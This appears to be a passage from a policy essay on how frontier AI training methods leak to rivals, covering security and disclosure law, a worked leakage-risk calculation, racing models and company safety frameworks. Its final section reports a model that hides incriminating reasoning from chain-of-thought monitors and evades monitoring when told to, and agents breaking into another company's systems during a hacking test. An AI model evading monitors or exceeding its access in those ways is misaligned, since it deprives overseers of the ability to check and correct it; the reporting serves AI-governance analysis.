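Companies have to register when they sell a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. This requirement does not cover an engineer who takes a job in Singapore. China has dealt less formally with the risk that people will take knowledge abroad. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

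### Duties to secure and disclose

Newer AI laws impose security duties on developers even if they export nothing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights against theft and tampering. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security, and its security clause doesn't mention training methods.

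| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| What developers must secure | Unreleased weights | Follows California closely since amendments in 2026 | Models and the buildings and machines that hold them; the detailed measures concern unreleased weights |
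| What they may leave out of published documents | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

The duty to report thefts also focuses on weights. Under California's SB 53, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. The hacker who read OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 took discussions of methods but no weights, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report that break-in under SB 53.

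The EU's AI Act, which the code of practice helps companies follow, requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. A non-binding explanatory passage adds that companies could achieve this by securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets", which include methods as well as weights. The code turns the duty into measures such as background checks for staff who could get access to unreleased weights. Someone who knows the whole training recipe but can't access the weights could fall outside those checks.

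In Europe, developers must also keep technical documents that describe how they trained a model, including their main design choices and the reasons for them, and give these to regulators on request. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The documents could be worth more to a competitor than much of what companies are supposed to guard under the code.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but it is not yet known whether these will cover methods.

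Legislators had a legal reason to allow redactions. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so a government that promises to keep them confidential and then publishes them may owe the owner compensation. SB 53 limits redactions by requiring a company that removes a passage to say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. A company that hid something only because it was embarrassing would break this rule, but an outsider who can't read the passage would struggle to prove it.

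### Classification and vetting

Some people want the state to protect AI methods directly, as it protects the designs of nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about those designs is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if they have never worked for the government. No similar law covers AI. The president's order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or pays someone to produce, so officials can't simply declare a private company's training recipe secret. They can keep a patent application secret, but AI companies rarely describe their best methods in one. To protect those methods directly, Congress would have to pass a new law or the government would have to bring the research under its own contracts.

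Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed phasing in security duties. Companies would first report how they protect their training runs. Requirements for computers, buildings and staff would then tighten as models became more dangerous, with intelligence agencies helping at the highest levels. Eventually the United States and its allies might train the largest models together at heavily secured sites. Governments could enforce the requirements strongly by denying advanced chips to any company that refused.

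Belfield's plan depends on dangerous models needing enormous amounts of compute, which regulators can detect. He accepts that there would be much less reason for it if methods improved significantly. At the historical rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 calculations using about 3.5 × 10^25 a year later, and an eighth of the original amount after two years. A regulator who watches only for training runs above 10^26 would miss both. This is perhaps the best argument for state secrecy, because keeping efficient methods from spreading would give regulators more time before small developers could build dangerous models undetected.

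Secrecy can provide that time only if other developers don't find the methods themselves. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that countries shouldn't give up safety rules for leads that disappear so quickly. The same figures could be used to argue against heavy secrecy, which also gives up a lot for a short lead. But they measure test scores and don't show how Chinese developers caught up. If stolen methods accounted for much of their progress, better secrecy would have made the lead last longer.

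The effect on staff is a more serious objection. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. A classified programme would exclude many of them, and some would take what they know elsewhere. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California whom officials suspected of being a communist. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

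Toner therefore wants targeted checks on people with access to highly sensitive secrets, and warns against broad measures aimed at immigrants. She says state employment laws may discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff closely enough to catch spies, and asks Congress to consider removing such barriers. Federal law also generally forbids employers to turn away permanent residents because they aren't citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A company could therefore probably reserve its most secret compartments for citizens only if the government required it. Toner's approach would do less than classification to stop a determined state, but companies could adopt it without losing a large part of their workforce.

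Classification would also make outside scrutiny harder. Toner lists information that she thinks the public or the government should have, such as test results, the goals companies train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking a model is safe, and how far AI has taken over their own research. She argues that little of this overlaps with trade secrets. That seems right for the first three, but Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment suggest that evidence about automated research often does. For such sensitive material, she suggests disclosure to the government or to an auditor working in the company's offices. She points out that spies can already target the company's copy, so disclosure adds only the risk from a second copy, which might be very small at a secure government site.

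## How to count leakage in a decision to proceed

Once a developer has created a method, other developers may obtain it by any of the routes above and use it with less care. A developer that counts only the risk from its own use of the method therefore leaves out part of the risk it creates, even if it has good reason to think its own use is safe.

The question of leakage arises when a developer decides internally to proceed with researching, training or using a system or method, even if it never releases the result. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argued that safety tests just before release come too late, because thieves can steal a model or an algorithmic secret that the company has not released. METR added that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a model from sale, but the weights can still be stolen for as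 long as it keeps them. Methods are even harder to take back, because staff remember them after the company deletes the weights.

### Combining the routes

The numbers in this example are made up. A developer is considering a new method and sees five ways it could get out over the next two years: a departing engineer, a spy, a break-in, a careless supplier, or clues in a product. It gives each a 10% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that the method stays secret is 0.9^5, or 59%. The leakage probability, meaning the chance that at least one outside party obtains the method by any route, is therefore 41%. A manager who read five reports, each giving a 10% chance for one route, could easily mistake 10% for the overall risk.

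The routes may not be independent, since a state that targets the company will probably try several at once. That would bring the leakage probability below 41%, though never below 10%. A longer period raises the probability, to 65% over four years at the same rate.

### Adding the harm

Suppose the developer has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe with the method, and each of its four rivals would have a 3% chance. For simplicity, assume that either all four rivals get the method or none do. If they get it, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.97^4, or 11.5%. They have a 50% chance of finding the method without the developer's help.

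If the developer abstains, the total risk is half of 11.5%, or 5.7%. If it proceeds, the rivals lack the method only if they fail to find it and it doesn't leak. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.59, or about 30%, so there is a 70% chance that they have it, which contributes a risk of 8.1%. The developer's own risk of 0.5% brings the total to 8.5%, after a small correction for the chance that both cause a catastrophe.

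Proceeding therefore adds 2.8 percentage points of risk, more than five times the 0.5 that the developer counted. The result depends heavily on whether the rivals would have found the method anyway:

| Chance that rivals find the method alone | Total risk if the developer abstains | Total risk if it proceeds | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.2% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 5.7% | 8.5% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 10.3% | 11.2% | 0.9 |
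| 100% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.4 |

A shortcut gives nearly the same answers. The added risk is roughly a + (1 − q) × L × R, where a is the developer's own risk, q is the chance that rivals find the method on their own, L is the probability of leakage, and R is the rivals' combined risk. Better security lowers L. In the 50% case, halving L would cut the added risk from 2.8 points to about 1.6.

The 2.8-point increase from proceeding assumes that a leak reaches all four rivals. If it reached only one, the increase would be 1.1 points, but the method could then leak again through that rival's staff, suppliers or products.

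This calculation leaves out the benefits, so it doesn't settle whether to proceed. Some people may think that a method that helps doctors or protects computers justifies 2.8 points of risk, although most benefits wouldn't justify a risk of catastrophe. The developer would be wrong to weigh the benefits against 0.5 points instead of 2.8.

### "Others will do it anyway"

Developers can reply that abstaining achieves little because somebody else will soon find the method. This may be correct for an ordinary refinement that several companies are close to finding. In the table, if rivals have a 90% chance of finding the method on their own, a leak rarely changes anything, and proceeding adds only 0.9 points.

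But the reply depends on an estimate, which can be wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Rotblat was right that others would find the physics, but he could infer little from that about how soon Germany would have a weapon.

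The reply also leaves out the value of delay. In a changed version of the example, the rivals are certain to find the method in two years, but a leak would give it to them now. Safety researchers use those two years to reduce each rival's risk from 3% to 1%. If the developer abstains, the total risk is 3.9%. If it proceeds, there is a 41% chance that the rivals get the method early, when their combined risk is still 11.5%, and the total rises to 7.5%. Proceeding adds 3.5 percentage points of risk, even though the rivals were certain to find the method anyway.

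Delay is only worth this much if somebody uses the time. In a RAND analysis, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it, so controls on access delay its spread only for a limited time. Sytsma wants governments to use that time to put safeguards in place, especially around the other inputs a person needs to cause harm with an AI capability, which may stay scarce after the models have spread.

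Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an economic model to estimate how much a delay can achieve. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage of development to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan chose that rate to fit a scenario written by the AI Futures Project, so it isn't evidence about real research. When Gan sets the rate of learning to zero, delay makes things worse in the model, because people live with dangerous systems for longer and are no better prepared.

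The reply has another weakness when every developer uses it. Suppose five developers each go ahead because each thinks the other four probably will. Each can correctly say that its own decision adds less than a point, yet if all five abstained, the risk from the method would be zero. The 90% in the table consists partly of other developers' guesses about each other, so an agreement among the five could change it, while one developer acting alone mostly can't. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than when the same rule binds all of them.

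### Why estimates may run low

In a large company, the security department guards against break-ins, managers and lawyers deal with departing staff, and product teams decide what customers can see. Each group may judge the risk of a leak through its own area acceptable, and it may be no one's job to combine those judgments.

Companies may also base their leakage estimates on work about model weights. METR named the theft of algorithmic secrets as a danger, but its recommendation on theft was to secure model weights. A developer that counts only the spy and the break-in, which also threaten weights, gets a leakage probability of 19% instead of 41%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that opposes a race to build AI as capable as people, similarly notes in a footnote that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could still eliminate a substantial part of a leader's lead.

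Most of the harm would also fall on people outside the company. In Gan's model, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three have at stake. A company deciding alone counts only its own loss. To accept another month of delay, it would require a reduction in danger about 33 times as large as the three would require if they decided together. Most of this gap arises because a company that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of winning. Even if the companies decided together, they would not count the harm to people who don't own part of an AI company.

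In Gan's model, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario and isn't a forecast. Gan also set the strength of the contest to make the companies race at an assumed speed, so the model offers a possible explanation for such a race but no evidence that real companies behave this way.

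Finally, the people who understand a new method best are often the ones who invented it and want to use it. They can get the answer wrong without being dishonest. In the original example, they might lower the chance of each route from 10% to 5%, lower each rival's risk from 3% to 2%, and raise the chance that rivals find the method alone from 50% to 70%. Each change would be easy to defend, but together the changes would reduce the added risk from 2.8 points to 1.0. A developer could guard against this by having people with no stake in the project choose the numbers before they see the result.

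### When several developers decide separately

So far only one developer has had to decide. If several have the same method, each will judge it independently, and the unilateralist's curse described earlier applies. Suppose the method does more harm than good, and each of five developers has a 20% chance of wrongly judging that it doesn't. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

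In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the curse arises even though every party wants what is best for everyone and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Commercial rewards would add another reason to go ahead. Leakage also makes the curse worse, because one developer's mistake can give the method to the other four, including those that decided against it.

One cautious developer can't do much about the curse. If it always abstains, there is still a 59% chance that at least one of the other four goes ahead. If the five decide by majority vote, at least three must misjudge the method for it to go ahead wrongly, and the chance of that is about 6%. Both figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together, and a vote will help less.

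Some of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose are hard to apply to secret methods. The obvious one is to share evidence and reasoning, but a developer can't ask four competitors whether a method is dangerous without revealing something about it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases the disclosure is itself the disputed step.

A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. It asks how good the method is likely to be if everyone else has considered and rejected it, and goes ahead only if its own estimate exceeds a threshold. In the paper's example, the true values of projects and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is 0.54 when two parties could act and 1 when four could. The developer has to guess how many others have the method, which is hard when they all keep it secret. It could instead imagine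 how a vote among them would go and abide by the likely result.

Scientists have sometimes made this kind of decision together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming. AI companies have more to lose by waiting than the microbiologists did, and they are much less open with each other about their work.

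People who act against the majority have also done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that strong pressure to conform may have made past societies too cautious. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post defending such rebels, remarks that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop others from acting. That is a reasonable warning, but Ellsberg risked prison for acting alone. An AI company can expect to make money by going ahead with a profitable method, so it mostly doesn't face the pressure to conform that could justify more unilateral action.

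### What rivals know about each other

Leaks spread methods and also news about who is ahead, and that news can change how much risk developers take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) compares races in which no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or each team knows everyone's. It uses the racing model described earlier, in which caution slows a team down. The model includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival. At full enmity, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

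The following chances of disaster come from their formulas, for teams whose capability could be anywhere between 0 and 2. Giving up all caution adds at most 1 to a team's score.

| What teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

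Two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's have little reason to cut corners. A small cut in caution slightly raises a team's chance of winning but makes every win more dangerous, and in this case the two effects cancel out only at full caution. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, since it can expect to lose otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a narrow lead knows it must give up caution to stay ahead.

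In the model, more information is sometimes safer. When enmity between teams is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, there is less danger if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own. But it is never more dangerous if teams know no one's capability, not even their own, than in either of those cases.

One experiment offers some evidence that position in a race affects caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying.

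The researchers had expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The first result was robust, but the effect of being behind was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. If that effect is real, a leak could make a follower more cautious by helping it catch up, but make the leader more reckless. Players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people behave when strangers would bear the harm.

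Gan seems to reach the opposite conclusion about sharing. In Gan's model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead of the others, so they would gain nothing by racing and would slow to the pace they would choose together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams learn about each other's capability but keep their own advantages. A leak fits neither model completely. It may narrow a lead without preventing anyone from taking a new one, which leaves the incentive to race in place. Gan also notes that in practice companies publish late, that they would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read what they published.

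A rumour or a safety warning can spur competitors by suggesting that a company may have made progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI has described starting a targeted effort on the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The paper models a company that finds a dangerous capability and must choose whether to warn the people who could defend against it. The warning contains no technical details, but advanced projects find such dangers more often, so a competitor infers that the company may be ahead. In the model, companies that would lose most if rivals pursued them therefore stay silent more often.

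In Ding's model, a company that warns others only to prevent a shared accident still lowers the risk on balance, because it would stay silent if the risk from others pursuing the method outweighed the protection. If companies are paid to warn, however, they may issue warnings that do more harm than good. A developer that publicly explains why it rejected a method faces a similar problem. The explanation may help defenders, but competitors also learn from it that there is something worth finding.

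### Yudkowsky's case for closed research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, drew up perhaps the most demanding standard for keeping methods secret. Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017, set out what a project would need in order to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, without disaster. He graded each criterion from "token" upwards. These are his standards for an adequate project:

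| Criterion | What counts as adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone on the governing board understands how hard and dangerous it is to make AGI pursue the right goals |
| Research closure | All staff agree to keep findings inside the project, and only people who need a finding receive it |
| Operational security | Major governments can't steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort |
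| Commitment to the common good | Leaders and staff commit to preserving human values and put avoiding harm to humanity first |
| Alignment mindset | The technical leader can invent new safety measures and has the power to insist on them |
| Resources | A two-year lead over everyone else |

The security standard is roughly that of RAND's ISL4, which is meant to stop a leading state's ordinary operations. Yudkowsky also thought a merged project would be only as closed as its less closed part.

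He expected even a careful project to spend at least a year with a system that it could not yet safely use to protect the world, but that anyone could make catastrophic by removing the safeguards. He thought a leak of the code during that year would be fatal. If only the key ideas and lessons leaked, others could build an unsafe version with about a tenth of the labour. In the formula above, this makes R close to 100%. With the same leakage probability and a 50% chance that rivals find the method on their own, proceeding would add about 21 points of risk.

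Yudkowsky gave no calculation for his figure of a tenth, which implies a much larger saving than Ben Cottier found. Cottier estimated that published training settings had saved 8% of the compute needed to copy GPT-3, but he was studying one part of a recipe, while Yudkowsky had in mind everything a project had learned. A recipient would still need the chips, however much labour it saved.

Yudkowsky wrote that at the "token" level of closure, somebody always objects that another group will probably publish a similar idea in six months. He treated this as an excuse. The objection is probably true for most refinements, and a six-month delay may matter little for them. But six months could be very valuable if the method makes catastrophe likely, so judging the objection requires an estimate of what people could do with that time.

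Closed research also makes it hard for outsiders to check the other five criteria. Yudkowsky saw a related problem with military-grade security. He doubted that anyone able to provide it would also be a trustworthy authority.

### The case for a careful leader

One argument for proceeding is that if careful developers abstain, less careful ones will lead. A careful developer that stays ahead can study dangers before others meet them, build defences and show which precautions work. On this view, the calculation above understates the case for proceeding because it assumes that going ahead does nothing to make rivals safer.

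In the example, if rivals have a 50% chance of finding the method on their own, proceeding lowers the total risk only if it cuts each rival's risk from 3% to below about 1.9%. If they have a 90% chance, a cut to about 2.7% is enough. The argument for a careful leader is therefore much stronger when rivals are close behind, though that is also when the leader has the least time to be careful.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in an interview with ChinaTalk about the United States and China that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on making its own systems safe. If the two were evenly matched, he said, each would have to worry that the other's AI was unsafe and that the other would use it to dominate them, which would leave no options. He favoured export controls partly because they can preserve a lead by slowing the follower, so the leader doesn't have to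 go faster.

Amodei's proposal to use the lead for safety work depends on the lead lasting. A quarter of the lead is six months if the lead is two years, but only one month if it is four months. Abiri argues against trading safety rules for such short leads, which is not what Amodei proposes, but a lead that disappears within months still leaves little time for safety work.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading country and a follower, finds that the follower closes the gap faster if it depends little on the spread of knowledge. A follower that does depend on the leader's methods would catch up more slowly if the leader stopped producing them, so abstaining could delay both countries.

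The leader also has to use its lead for safety when the time comes, and its rivals must not respond by taking more risks. Gan tested the effect of requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research instead of 5%. The companies race faster because the danger is lower, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that mind losing less take fewer risks, which suggests that trust and shared aims between competitors would help.

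The leader's safety work must also reach its rivals, while its most dangerous methods stay secret. A technique that makes only the leader's own models safer reduces the 0.5% in the example, which is the smallest part of the total. The 11.5% falls only if other developers adopt the technique or the leader builds defences that protect people from those developers' systems. Some techniques make models both safer and more capable, and a careful leader has to redo the leakage calculation for those.

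## How developers have counted leakage so far

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do before training or using such a model. A developer that accounts for the chance of its methods reaching others could explain its reasoning there. But most of the security measures in these frameworks are meant to prevent the theft of model weights.

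### What the frameworks cover

Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, xAI a Risk Management Framework and Meta a Frontier AI Framework. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Company and version | What the security measures protect | Against whom | How competitors enter the decision to proceed |
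|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Weights | Up to roughly RAND's level 4 for weights, as a recommendation to the whole industry | Compares its models and safeguards with theirs |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Mainly models and the systems that hold them | No particular grade of attacker | May relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without similar safeguards |
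| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weights | RAND's levels 2 to 4, depending on the model's abilities | Considers its measures worth much less unless other developers adopt them too |
| xAI, August 2025 | Critical information about its models, and the reasoning they write out | Motivated attackers who don't work for a state | No explicit step |
| Meta, February 2025 | Models too dangerous to release | Hackers in general | Asks whether the model alone would make a catastrophe possible |

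xAI comes closest to treating know-how as something that can spread. It undertakes to guard against large-scale extraction of its models' written reasoning, because others can use that text to reproduce advanced abilities with far less compute. This covers distillation, but not an engineer who leaves xAI with a training recipe in mind.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer of highly dangerous models should be able to argue that using its products or stealing its weights won't make anyone much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This standard doesn't cover someone who learns how to train a similar model. The policy would not require developers that follow a credible set of safety rules to defend their weights against each other, because a theft by a careful company does less harm. The same reasoning would apply to methods.

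Anthropic's security plans go further than its tests for proceeding. In non-binding plans from October 2024, still on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company proposed several clearance levels to control which staff could see training techniques and settings. It also planned to sweep its offices for listening devices and to monitor access to valuable intellectual property as well as weights.

These frameworks mention competitors mostly as a reason to go ahead. Suppose Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that other companies' systems would be dangerous anyway. Its risk report must then compare its systems' abilities and its safeguards with those of its competitors. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve the report.

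This analysis estimates q in the formula from the previous section, the chance that rivals get there on their own, but it has no step for estimating L, the chance that the company's work helps them get there. A developer that estimates q and leaves out L will underestimate the risk of going ahead. Anthropic could add this step without changing its policy, since its risk reports must also cover any other considerations material to the risk.

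Outside reviewers also concentrate on models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper describes containment as security that stops people from stealing a model, or the model from copying itself elsewhere. A company could score well on containment while leaving its training recipes exposed.

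All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many rely on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. A company that has set no limit on risk can't tell whether a 41% chance of leakage would be too much.

Companies also have a legal reason to stay vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promised to keep the chance of a leak below 10% would give regulators a specific commitment to enforce.

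### Anthropic's narrower insider standard

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy about the ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections it planned for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard had explicitly excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had recruited or coerced. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard.

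Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two dangers the standard addressed. For weapons, it worried about many people getting a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to happen through a trick that gets round the safeguards than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. For AI that automates research, it expected the danger to come from the AI sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

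Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic did publish the change, with a marked-up copy of the policy, and described it as minor.

The timing looks bad, but the reasons should be assessed separately. The argument about weapons is incomplete even for weights, because a thief who posted a stolen model online would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. The risk from a small number of employees is not necessarily small either. If each person had the 0.5% chance of leaking that Dean assumed for methods, a group of 50 would have a 22% chance of including at least one leaker. Stealing weights is harder than passing on a method, so the figure for weights should be lower.

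Neither reason applies to methods. Far more employees know part of a training recipe than could copy the weights, and an AI that speeds up research gives each of them more to pass on. The standard concerned weights, and Anthropic didn't claim it covered methods. But a reader who took it as a measure of the company's protection against spies would have been misled about how well methods were protected.

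An earlier change followed similar reasoning. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation, explaining that they had not yet reached potentially harmful levels of ability. It had considered whether a copy of those models would be dangerous but, at least in its public explanation, not how far copying would help a competitor build the next model. In February 2026 it reported the large Chinese campaigns to distil Claude. These didn't disprove a forecast, because Anthropic had not predicted that nobody would try.

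### Anthropic's conditional promise to pause

Anthropic based its first policy, in 2023, on if-then commitments that required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development, regardless of what anyone else did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026. The company argued that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

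The company now promises to delay only in certain circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar case. The company clarified in a later revision that it may still choose to pause in other circumstances.

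A leak could release Anthropic from the first of these promises. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and has paused development until a safety problem is solved. If its methods reach a competitor and the lead falls to one month, the company may decide that the lead is no longer significant and resume development before the problem is solved. Anthropic therefore has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep its methods secret.

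Two months before the change, Stelling and colleagues warned about companies that measure their risk against their competitors'. If each company lowers its standards because the others' are low, standards can fall across the whole industry without any company appearing to add much risk. Anthropic partly addresses this in its policy by committing to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies, so readers should at least be able to see the total risk.

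Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company achieves much less than a pause by all of them, as in Gan's economic model. But Anthropic assumes that the other companies' progress doesn't depend on its own. Rivals make some of their progress by learning a leading developer's methods through its products, its former staff and spying, so they would lose a source of new methods if it stopped developing them. How much this matters depends on the leakage probability, for which Anthropic has published no estimate.

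### The design of OpenAI's Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, The Information's article *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra used a design called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. This design can make a model more capable but its reasoning harder to follow.

People and monitoring programs may notice a reasoning model planning something it shouldn't if they read its chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers. An ordinary transformer uses each of its layers once for every word or part of a word it writes. A looped transformer uses some of its layers several times before writing each one, so it does more of its work in numbers that nobody can read.

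The news alarmed safety researchers partly because of an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of hacking ability. Three outside investigators, including Greenblatt, relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened. Greenblatt wrote that the reported design might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Tech Brew's *Astra's black box problem*.

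OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied the next day. In a post quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), he called the reporting confused and said he wanted to prevent it from starting "a race into unmonitorability". He also said that the number of steps Astra computes in sequence before it writes anything is within a factor of two of the number for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Gizmodo pointed out that he didn't deny that OpenAI had used the technique. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

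OpenAI has confirmed that monitoring has become harder. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling the content of its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. According to The Stack, OpenAI was confident that changes to the model's architecture had not caused this, and linked it to the model's growing ability to solve problems without writing anything down.

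The evidence therefore differs from claim to claim:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Astra uses a looped design | Reported by The Information; OpenAI has not denied it |
| OpenAI limited how far it used the design | Reported by The Information; OpenAI staff have said the same |
| Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| The looped design made it harder to monitor | OpenAI denies this; outsiders can't check |
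| OpenAI deliberately hid reasoning to gain ability | Not confirmed, as TNW (2026) noted |
| Other companies will copy the design and take it further | A prediction |

Some specialists doubted that the design mattered much in itself. Raschka thought The Information might have misunderstood the technique, and pointed out that repeating layers doesn't suppress the chain of thought. A model that does more computation per word may need to write fewer steps, but the same is true of an ordinary model with more layers.

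Greenblatt welcomed Pachocki's disclosure but thought it left the main question open. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that OpenAI might be able to increase the number of repeats later with little or no extra training, whereas adding layers to an ordinary model means training it again. Pachocki's figure applies to the current setting and doesn't rule out a higher one.

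### Whether Astra gives others a technique to copy

Several critics worried less about Astra than about what other companies would do next. The newsletter Obsolete called the looping technique a ladder of capabilities "that anyone can climb". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Researchers inside OpenAI also feared that rivals would not keep to OpenAI's limit, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI's upcoming Astra model uses a looping technique* (2026), a newsletter's summary of The Information's report.

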